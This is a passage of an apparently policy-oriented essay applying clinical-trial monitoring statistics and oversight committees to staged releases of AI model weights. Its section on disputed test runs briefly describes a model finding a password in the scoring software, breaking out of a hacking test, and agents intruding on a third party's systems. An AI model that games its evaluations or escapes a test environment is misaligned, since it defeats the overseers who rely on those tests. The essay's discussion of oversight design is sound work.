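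Error spending measures progress by the amount of evidence gathered, not by the number of days. For a model release, the fraction of evidence gathered might be the share of planned test tasks completed, or the share of planned partner sessions that reviewers have checked. A developer at day 30 of a 60-day window has little of its planned evidence if partners have hardly used the model. A window defined only in days, such as Z.ai's two weeks, doesn't account for how much evidence has been gathered.

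### Stopping for futility

Researchers may also stop a trial because it is very unlikely to succeed, which they call stopping for futility. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far and some assumption about the rest:

conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t)]

Here z is the current z-score, t is the fraction of the data collected, c is the z-score needed at the end, and θ is the average final z-score expected under the assumed treatment effect. One trial of a hepatitis B drug had a z-score of −0.36 with 44% of its data collected. Its chance of success was 25% if the drug worked as well as the researchers had originally hoped (θ = 3), and 0.2% if the drug did nothing. Boards often consider stopping when the chance of success under the hoped-for effect drops below 10% or 20%.

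A developer can use the same reasoning to end a test early. In the invented release plan, the developer publishes if the model completes 5 or fewer of 40 break-ins. Suppose it completes its fifth on task 20. To pass, it must fail all 20 remaining tasks, and even a safe model that completes 10% of such tasks has only a 12% chance of doing that (0.9²⁰). Stopping there would skip half the tasks. It would halt a few safe models that might have passed the full test, but it could never cause a dangerous model to be released, because it only turns possible passes into halts.

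The interim and final analyses must measure the same thing. The board of the lung-cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 stopped it for futility when conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis used the investigators' judgements of whether the disease had progressed, while the final analysis used central reviewers' judgements and included some extra follow-up. A developer could make the same mistake by using its own automatic scoring at the halfway point and an outside laboratory's scoring at the end.

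### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

A trial usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In MERIT-HF, which tested metoprolol in patients with heart failure, the board required a z-score of 3.5 to stop early for benefit, but only about −2.6 to stop for harm, easing later to −2.3 (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999). Doctors had not previously recommended such drugs for heart failure because they might be harmful. Doctors also need strong evidence before they adopt any new treatment, but there is little reason to keep giving patients an unproven drug just to be certain that it harms them.

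Boards still need some protection against overreacting to early results. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, the death rate was two standard errors higher among patients on the drug. The board let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients the drug turned out to reduce deaths by 15%.

The case for asymmetry is stronger with model weights than in clinical trials. DeMets and colleagues warn that a mistaken early stop can permanently damage a good treatment's reputation. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) write in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, a standard textbook, that after a premature stop there is "no putting the train back on the track". With weights, proceeding is the irreversible step, so a developer can set a boundary for harm that a trial board would consider too easily crossed.

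### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A boundary for harm turned out to matter in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, assuming this would keep them alive. CAST began enrolling patients in 1987 to test three of these drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) against placebo. Some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone the placebo.

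The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were confident enough to propose testing only for benefit. The monitoring board asked for stricter evidence of benefit and added a matching boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman write in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the board did not expect to need the harm boundary.

| Board meeting | Sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, drugs against placebo | Share of expected events | z-score | Boundary for harm |
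|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 19 against 3 | 5% | −3.43 | −3.22 |
| April 1989 | 35 against 13 | 16% | −3.22 | −2.97 |

In September the board had chosen to see the groups labeled only X and Y. It decided that 22 events were too few to act on and did not calculate whether the difference between the groups crossed the boundary. Late reports from hospitals later changed the September count to 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence for stopping would have weakened afterward. By April the difference had held up after a search for missing reports, and the board stopped encainide and flecainide. Of the 730 patients on those two drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

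The drugs tested in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. Suppressing irregular heartbeats was a surrogate, an easily measured result that stands in for the one people care about. A model's refusal rate is also a surrogate. A developer can raise it from 80% to 99% during a staged release and leave the published weights just as dangerous, because users will fine-tune the refusals away. The September count in CAST also shows why a stopping rule needs a procedure for late data. Misuse reports can take weeks to reach a developer and longer to confirm, so the rule should specify which reports count at each decision and require a search for missing reports before the final decision.

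The board described its boundary for harm as advisory and reserved the right to use judgement. US regulators accept this in modern trials. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on adaptive trial designs* reports that companies wanting such flexibility should state in advance that a committee may depart from the rule and list the factors that could lead it to do so. The rule in the previous section also allows departures, but only in the direction of greater caution.

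### Dose escalation and the 3+3 rule

The closest medical match to a staged release is a trial that looks for the highest tolerable dose of a new cancer drug. Researchers give a low dose to a few patients, check for serious side effects and decide whether to give the next patients more. Each dose corresponds to a stage of release. These trials come earlier in drug testing than large trials like CAST, which compare two groups at one dose.

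The most common procedure is the 3+3 rule, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a course held in Brussels in 1972. The researchers first agree which side effects are dose-limiting, meaning bad enough to prevent a dose increase. They then follow these steps at each dose.

1. Treat three patients.
2. If none has a dose-limiting side effect, move to the next dose.
3. If two or three have one, stop. The dose below becomes the highest tolerable dose.
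4. If exactly one has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new patients is affected, and otherwise stop.

Suppose each patient has a probability p of a dose-limiting side effect. The probability that none of the first three is affected is (1 − p)³. The probability that exactly one is affected is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all be unaffected, which has probability (1 − p)³. The chance of moving up is therefore

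(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| Patients who would have a dose-limiting side effect | Chance that the researchers increase the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The 3+3 rule is completely specified in advance, with clear observations, exact thresholds and no room for discretion. Yet if a dose seriously harms three patients in ten, researchers who follow the rule will still move to a higher dose about half the time, because the groups are so small. If none of three patients is affected, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of serious harm is 63%.

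A developer could easily write an equally weak release rule. Suppose it gives a model to three partners and proceeds if none reports a serious problem. If exactly one does, it asks three more partners and proceeds only if they report nothing. If each partner has a 30% chance of finding the problem in a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, the developer would proceed with 49% of dangerous models and 91% of safe ones. A safe model would be only 1.8 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one.

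Dose escalation is safer than a single step's error rate would imply, because a mistake at one dose often shows up at the next. If three successive doses have side-effect rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the chance that a 3+3 trial moves past all three is 0.91 × 0.49 × 0.17, or about 8%. A staged release can benefit in the same way while the model is hosted. But once the developer publishes the weights, there is no later stage at which to discover a mistake, so the decision to publish needs to be much more reliable than a 3+3 step.

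*A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses of 131I*, a thyroid-cancer trial, included a table showing the chance of escalating the dose for each true rate of side effects. The chance was above 95% if the true rate was 5%, and below 5% if it was 70%. Developers could include a similar table with their release rules to show how likely they would be to release a model at each level of danger, which the threshold alone does not show.

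#### Using all the data

The continual reassessment method uses what was learned at earlier doses, almost all of which the 3+3 rule ignores. Researchers start with a curve that relates dose to the risk of side effects, update it after each patient or small group, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a chosen target, such as 25%.

*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials of Molecularly Targeted Agents* compared 84 cancer trials. The 41 trials that used the 3+3 rule treated an average of nine patients each above the tolerable dose. The six that used a modified continual reassessment method averaged four, and treated about as many patients below the tolerable dose as the 3+3 trials did. Six trials is a small sample, and the researchers who chose the newer method may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would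 expect from a method that uses more of the data.

The corresponding approach for a model released in several sizes is to fit a curve to the smaller ones and predict the next. The prediction is accurate only if the next model follows the same curve. GPT-2's credibility score rose from 6.07 to 6.72 between the 355M and 774M models. If each proportional increase in size had continued to add the same amount, the 1.5B model would have scored about 7.3, but it scored 6.91. That prediction was too high, which is the safer error. A dangerous skill that appears suddenly at the largest size would make the prediction too low, so a prediction can help a developer decide how carefully to test a model, but can't replace the test.

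### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Error spending still requires the researchers to plan a maximum amount of data. Between stages of a release, a developer may want to check the evidence every day without setting a maximum, which sequential tests allow. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s for checking the quality of manufactured goods. The tester updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops as soon as the ratio goes above one limit or below another.

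In the break-in test, as before, a safe model completes 10% of the tasks and a dangerous one 30%. The running ratio starts at 1. When the model fails a task, the tester multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, because failure is more probable for a safe model. When it succeeds, the tester divides the ratio by 3, since 0.1/0.3 is one third. The developer might proceed when the ratio reaches 100 and halt when it falls to 0.1. With these thresholds, the developer would proceed if the model failed its first 19 tasks and halt if it succeeded at its first three.

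| | Fixed test: 40 tasks, publish at 5 or fewer | Running test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 0.9% | At most 1% |
| Safe models halted | 21% | At most 10% |
| Tasks needed | 40 | Roughly 35 on average if the model is safe, and about half as many if it is dangerous |

The running test does better here because it uses few tasks on clear cases and leaves the rest for close ones. But the developer can't know in advance how long the test will take.

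#### Evidence as winnings

The guarantee in the table comes from a more general idea, the e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In the break-in test, the bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, the average multiplier per task is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 9/7 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average.

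Under Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching $c. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses this inequality as the basis for such tests. Because the bound applies at every point in the game, a dangerous model has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, whether the developer checks once, every hour or whenever it chooses.

E-values are also useful during a hold, when a result is promising but inconclusive and the developer wants more evidence. Gathering that evidence with an ordinary test raises the false-positive rate. *Safe Testing* (2019) shows how to combine e-values from successive batches of data and keep the false-positive guarantee. If a first laboratory's test ends with a value of 10 and the developer then commissions a second test that also reaches 10 on new tasks, the combined value is 100.

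The method also suits monitoring for misuse, if the developer bets that the model is dangerous rather than safe. Suppose a developer expects an average of two confirmed serious reports a month from a safe hosted model and six from a dangerous one, and that reports arrive independently. After n reports in t months, the evidence of danger is 3ⁿ × e⁻⁴ᵗ. If the developer halts when this reaches 20, a safe model has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a halt.

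| Day | Reports expected if safe | Reports expected if dangerous | Reports that cause a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 60 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

These guarantees cover only the hypothesis under test. A model that completes 20% of the break-ins is neither safe nor dangerous by the definitions above, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to it. A developer that considers 20% dangerous has to bet against 20%, which takes more tasks. The guarantees also don't correct for a test that draws out too little of the model's ability, or for a developer that discards unfavourable results before multiplying.

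### Where the comparison breaks down

The statistics of repeatedly checking accumulating data apply to weight releases almost unchanged, because they depend on how people use evidence, not on its subject. Much of the rest of a clinical trial has no direct equivalent in a weight release.

A trial has a control group, without which CAST's board could not have told whether the drugs were killing patients who were already sick. This problem arose in the first part of the trial, when every patient took a drug for a short initial period before joining a group. Deaths during this period seemed high, but the investigators had nothing to compare them with. When they continued with moricizine alone, they added a placebo group to the initial period. During that period, 15 patients on the drug and 3 on placebo died suddenly, and the board then stopped the drug.

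Once a developer publishes its weights, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but the developer can create control groups before publication. If more partners apply for hosted access than it can accept, the developer can choose among them by lottery and compare those who get in with those who have to wait. In Karnofsky's harmless-task test for amateurs, it can give some participants the model and others only existing tools. Neither experiment covers every use of public weights, but each measures what the model adds.

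Trials also have many events, each involving a different patient. CAST's investigators originally planned for 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. A staged release may produce no confirmed misuse at all, and any cases may share a source. Suppose a developer observes 200 accounts that belong to ten organisations, with a correlation of 0.5 between accounts in the same organisation. By the standard formula, they provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, independent accounts. If none misuses the model, the upper bound on the misuse rate is about 15%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent accounts would give. The developer can count organisations instead of accounts and rely mainly on test tasks, which it can produce in any number. With small counts, it should use exact probabilities, because the z-score boundaries assume large samples.

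Stopping rules are less reliable for weight releases than for drug trials because criminals, unlike a patient's heart, can change their behaviour to influence the result. If they read in a release plan that monitoring ends on day 60, some will wait until day 61. They can also learn which requests trigger the filters. A developer can partly compensate by paying skilled people to act as attackers and letting them change their methods when something fails. It can also publish the thresholds while keeping the test networks and monitoring methods secret. Since attackers keep learning after the test, the result should have an expiry date, after which the developer must test again before releasing the weights.

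The people at risk in a clinical trial are mostly its patients, who have agreed to take part and whose outcomes the researchers record. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims have not agreed to take part, and the attacker will not report the outcome. To find such harm, a developer has to collect reports from those who suffer or respond to it, such as hospitals, banks and software maintainers. The developer should arrange this reporting before the first stage and establish how many attacks they normally see.

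Trial results can also mislead when people apply them to a different population. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from heart-attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions. Staged releases of weights have a similar problem, because results from vetted early partners may not hold for the unvetted public. A developer can partly correct for this by having testers imitate the users whom the vetting excluded.

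When CAST's board acted in April 1989, the trial's sponsor alerted drug regulators in three countries and then the public, and doctors could stop prescribing. A developer that finds a problem after publishing weights has no comparable way to stop their use. Defenders can partly make up for this by preparing before release. The developer can wait for maintainers to repair flaws, and it can also agree with hospitals and other likely targets on whom to warn and how.

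Because released weights can't be recalled, a developer also shouldn't copy the shape of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which starts strict and becomes easier to cross. That shape makes sense in a trial because the final analysis has the most data and regulators can still withdraw the drug. In a staged release, moderate evidence is enough for the early, reversible steps, and the boundary should be strictest at the last step.

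## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Someone has to apply a release rule, even when its threshold is a number. In the invented plan, the developer publishes if a fine-tuned copy of the model completes 5 or fewer of 40 test break-ins. Suppose the laboratory records 4 clear successes and 4 runs that people could score either way. In two of the disputed runs, the model reached its target only after a test machine crashed and restarted with weaker settings. In another, it found the password in the scoring software instead of on the network. In the last, it took control of the target a few minutes after the time limit.

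If the scorers reject all four disputed runs, the total is 4, the model is about 0.2% likely to be dangerous on the assumptions used earlier, and the developer would publish. If they accept all four, the total is 8, the probability is about 35%, and the developer would halt.

Careful definitions could settle some of these disputes in advance, but not all of them. Some data may be missing when the decision is due, or something may happen that nobody listed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test. A rule based on the number of completed break-ins doesn't cover a model that breaks out of the test, so someone must have the authority to decide whether that counts.

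### Data monitoring committees

In clinical trials, much of this work falls to a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the results as they accumulate and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. A US advisory group proposed such committees in 1967 because the people running a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes how the committees should work. It was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

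The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, normally appoints the committee and pays its members. Most are clinicians, but the committee also includes a biostatistician and, for unusually risky trials, perhaps an ethicist. Apart from their fees, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment, which it treats as an intellectual conflict of interest. But it warns that defining independence too strictly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually worked with someone in the field.

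The same difficulty would arise with model weights. A committee judging a release should not include employees of rival AI companies or people who have campaigned for or against open models. A strict ban on campaigners would rule out many of the people who understand the subject best.

Before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols, the committee's members agree to a written charter. It specifies the questions they will answer, the recommendations they can make, when they will meet, how many must be present, and who may see each report. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results. If it will apply planned changes to the trial, the FDA wants it to discuss hypothetical results with the sponsor at the design stage, so that both know what each result would lead to.

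In a clinical trial, only the monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports normally see how the treatment groups compare. Company representatives can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but must leave before the closed session on results. A company that doesn't know the interim results can't adjust the trial to suit them. An AI developer can't be kept from learning how its own model performs, but an outside laboratory could withhold its scores until the developer has submitted the final weights. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed the laboratory's test.

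In a clinical trial, the sponsor can appoint a separate committee to judge whether a patient had a heart attack without knowing which treatment the patient received. The data monitoring committee does not make that judgment. The same separation would help with the disputed break-ins. The people scoring those four runs should not know that the model already has four successes, because they would then know that accepting two more would halt the release.

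A data monitoring committee can only recommend, and the sponsor decides. But the FDA asks committees to document their reasons, asks sponsors to report every safety-related recommendation, and may request the committee's records after the trial. A sponsor that ignores its committee will therefore have to explain why to the regulator whose approval it needs.

### The AstraZeneca dispute

In March 2021, the board monitoring the US trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine got the company to update its results within three days, even though the board had no power to give orders. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), not AstraZeneca, appointed the board's 11 members, according to Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), which carried a Washington Post report.

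| Data | Vaccine efficacy |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 February, announced by AstraZeneca on 22 March | 79%, from 141 cases of COVID-19 |
| Up to 16 March, as seen by the board | 75%, possibly falling to 69% |
| Full analysis, announced by AstraZeneca on 25 March | 76%, from 190 cases |

When the board first saw the 79% figure, it called the figure "unstable" because many possible cases still awaited a ruling. At a later meeting, the board saw the 75% figure and agreed that AstraZeneca could have the data, but strongly recommended that the company first resolve 33 remaining cases. AstraZeneca still announced the 79% figure, and that night the board wrote to the company and to government officials that AstraZeneca had chosen the most favorable figure instead of the most recent and complete one.

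Early the next morning, the NIH's infectious-disease institute made the board's concern public. According to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, the institute said AstraZeneca may have used outdated information and urged the company to work with the board. AstraZeneca agreed, and two days later it published *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021), which gave the 76% figure.

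AstraZeneca had a reasonable defence. *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the company said it had specified the February cut-off date in advance. Its plan required at least 75 confirmed cases for the interim analysis, and it had 141. The company followed its written rule and still announced a number that its own monitors considered misleading, because the rule did not cover cases where newer data pointed to a lower figure. An adjudicator for a weight release should be allowed to say that a result meets the threshold but no longer reflects the evidence.

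The board's conduct also drew criticism. BloombergQuint reported that AstraZeneca's executives were stunned that nobody had raised the concerns with them before the letter arrived. i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* argued that the board had undermined confidence in the vaccine and got its own efficacy figures wrong, since 76% was above the board's whole range.

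The board still seems to have been right to object. The trial gave twice as many people the vaccine as a placebo, so the published percentages allow a rough estimate of how the 49 additional cases were divided between the two groups. Those cases alone imply an efficacy of around two-thirds. With so few cases, this figure is imprecise, but it shows that the more recent evidence was less favourable than the headline figure. The vaccine worked either way, and the dispute was mainly about whether people could trust the company's account of it.

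The board had influence because it saw the data before the company did and did not owe its appointment to the company. A public body was also willing to publicise the board's objection, and AstraZeneca still needed the FDA's approval. A committee appointed by an AI developer would have none of these advantages unless someone arranged them. The board sent its letter on the night of 22 March, after AstraZeneca had announced its results. The company could still correct a percentage then, but a letter sent after model weights had been published would be too late.

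### Who could judge a weight release

Whoever decides that a threshold has been crossed needs to be independent of the developer, understand the tests, have access to the model and the results, and have some authority over what happens next. None of the obvious candidates is strong on all four.

| Adjudicator | Independence | Expertise | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety committee | Weak | Strong | Full | Whatever the company's leaders allow |
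| Contracted evaluator | Moderate; depends on being invited back | Strong in its specialities | Whatever the contract allows | Usually advice |
| Government institute | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Strong in some areas | Usually needs the developer's cooperation | Usually advice, unless other officials use legal powers |
| Mixed panel | Depends on who appoints it | Can be broad | Set by its charter | Set by its charter |

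#### The developer's own committee

AI developers have mostly kept the decision for themselves. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy, and the board can reverse the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relied on internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. The guidelines that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI after releasing GLM-5.3 (Tse et al.) recommend internal review boards and audits with full access to the weights, but do not assign the decision to anyone outside the developer.

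Stelling and colleagues studied twelve frameworks and found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

An internal committee is still useful because it can see all the internal evidence, act within hours and stop a bad release before outsiders hear of it. However, its members work for people who may want the model released.

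#### Government institutes

A government institute does not depend on the developer for money, and it may have classified knowledge of likely attackers. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, so an official assessment can come in time to inform the decision. But they could not order the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot, to delay the release. The US institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so a Chinese developer might suspect its motives even if its tests were sound. A joint assessment by institutes from several countries would be harder to dismiss.

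#### A mixed panel

A mixed panel would resemble a data monitoring committee. The developer might nominate one member, a government institute a second, and the people who would have to deal with an attack, such as hospitals or software maintainers, a third. Its charter would have to specify how many votes it takes to halt a release.

Suppose each member recognises a real threshold crossing 80% of the time, reports a crossing 10% of the time when none has occurred, and judges independently of the others.

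| Votes needed to halt | Real crossings that lead to a halt | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity would be a poor choice when publication is permanent, because the panel would miss about half of the real crossings. A sensible compromise is to let any one member trigger a hold and a specified retest, and any two order a halt. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because three members who read the same faulty laboratory report are likely to make the same mistake.

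### What METR could and could not do

The best recent test of a contracted reviewer came in 2026, when METR examined whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own policy for how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

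METR could read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

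METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. With an estimate this imprecise, no judge can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2. A rule with such a threshold should specify what happens when the range of plausible values includes it, and for published weights the rule should require a hold.

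Under the terms of access, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on what had been removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that outsiders must largely take METR's word for how it reached its conclusions.

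Redactions don't always have this effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had noted any missing information that was important to its conclusions.

METR could comment on Anthropic's decisions but not stop a release. Five days after the November review, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing alone doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

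In October, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. An evaluator with this much access would be well placed to judge a weight release, provided that it gave its verdict before the release and the verdict had some consequence.

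### The new audit requirements

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, so the auditors may start work without knowing what standards to check against. The reported commitment doesn't require the companies to follow the auditors' advice, so the auditors could only comment on a release. Z.ai and Moonshot, which published two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026, are not among the six.

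Illinois will go further and legally require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits, too, would let auditors comment on a particular release but not stop it. Z.ai made its weights public two weeks after offering hosted access, and an annual auditor would probably miss a decision made that quickly. The auditor could still check afterwards whether the developer had followed its own rule, and expecting that check might make the developer more careful.

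Such a check is worthwhile only if the developer has made a claim that can be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. A release rule would give auditors at least one such claim. They could check whether a model completed more than 5 of 40 break-ins and whether the developer published it anyway, which is easier than checking whether the model is "acceptably safe".

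### The Commerce Department's halt

The US government has shown that it can stop a release, at least temporarily. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had effectively created a licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

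The order worked because Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and could switch off access. If the company had published the weights on 11 June, the department could have ordered it to delete the files and perhaps made American websites remove their copies. But the department could not have withdrawn copies already on private computers or foreign servers. After 19 days, there might have been hundreds of thousands more copies.

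A government with the same legal power could still order a developer not to publish weights, but it would have to act before the first download. Officials would need to know that a release was coming and have the test results in time. A release plan with a fixed date for the adjudicator's verdict would give them both.

### From private advice to custody

An adjudicator's independence matters little if the developer can ignore its verdict without anyone finding out.

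| Authority | After the adjudicator reports a crossing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer can still publish, and outsiders may never know | Easy to ignore |
| Advice with a duty to publish | The developer can publish only after the verdict is public | Relies on reputation and regulators |
| Veto | The developer must not publish | May be hard to enforce in time |
| Third-party custody | The developer can't use the agreed release channel alone | The developer still has the weights |

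Private advice is probably sufficient for the early hosted stages, where mistakes are reversible and discussion may be franker out of public view. Releasing the weights should require, at minimum, publishing the verdict several days beforehand so that regulators, customers and defenders can respond. If the adjudicator reports a crossing and the developer proceeds anyway, everyone can then see the override. The override also makes a completed release weaker evidence about the model.

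The parties can limit redactions by agreeing in advance on what the adjudicator may always publish, such as the score, the threshold, whether the model crossed it, and any departures from the test plan. These details would reveal little about how the developer trained the model or how to carry out an attack.

A veto is stronger, but how much stronger depends on the remedy for ignoring it. If a contract only lets the adjudicator sue for damages after an unauthorised release, a court may award the adjudicator money but can't recall the weights. The veto is more useful if a court can block publication in advance, or if a regulator can impose a penalty large enough to deter the developer.

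Under third-party custody, someone other than the developer controls part of the release process. For example, the official download page might need two digital keys, one held by the developer and one by the adjudicator. This would prevent a hurried or accidental release through that page, but the developer could still deliberately upload the weights elsewhere, because it needs its own copy to run the hosted model. Encryption might eventually provide stronger control by making a model usable only after authorised decryption. Tse and colleagues call such methods conceptually promising, but say nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

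A more modest form of custody is already practical. When the developer submits its final weights, the adjudicator can calculate their hash and publish it with the verdict. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the version the laboratory tested. This would have been useful for GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Z.ai was still changing during the two-week delay.

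The best practical combination for the final decision to publish the weights is probably an outsider's veto, a public verdict and a published hash. A developer unwilling to grant the veto could still promise to publish the verdict before releasing the weights.

### Delay, capture, liability and leaks

Outside review takes time, and a useful model may lose much of its value while a committee arranges a meeting. The FDA similarly notes that a committee may be impractical for a short trial. Where oversight is still critical, it suggests planned pauses, for example before a dose increase. A developer can likewise choose its adjudicator, agree on the tests and reserve meeting dates before the first stage begins. The charter can set a deadline for the verdict, with a hold as the default if the adjudicator misses it. A slow adjudicator could then delay a good release, so the charter should also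 name a replacement.

Capture is harder to prevent. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if it takes no money. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. It has nevertheless criticised the company more than once. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

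Developers could appoint an evaluator for a fixed term and give up the power to dismiss them during a release, so that the evaluator has less reason to fear giving an unwelcome verdict. Several developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. A government institute would need different protections, such as publishing its methods, because the pressure on it is more likely to come from ministers than from the developer.

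Experts may also refuse to serve if they could be sued. Victims of an attack might blame an adjudicator who cleared the model, and investors might blame one who stopped its release. To reduce this risk, the adjudicator should certify only that the laboratory followed the test plan and whether the model crossed the threshold, not that the model is safe. Insurance can cover honest mistakes, but it shouldn't protect an adjudicator who hides a result or ignores a conflict of interest.

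Adding reviewers also adds people who could leak a model or its test results, and evaluators are attractive targets for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for public models from it in March, and that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

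A developer can reduce the risk of theft by having evaluators work on its own computers. Anthropic has given METR's team company hardware and office space, according to 春夏冬. But this arrangement lets the developer see more of the evaluators' work, so they need a private place to record their findings and a separate way to publish them. A laboratory that must hold its own copy of the weights should protect it as carefully as the developer does, and delete it if the verdict is to halt.

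## How discretion between stages weakens the evidence

An adjudicator without a veto can declare that a model has crossed the threshold, but the developer can still publish the weights. Outsiders can therefore learn less from a completed staged release, because a developer's decision to proceed is evidence of safety only if the developer would probably have halted had the model been dangerous.

### What overrides cost

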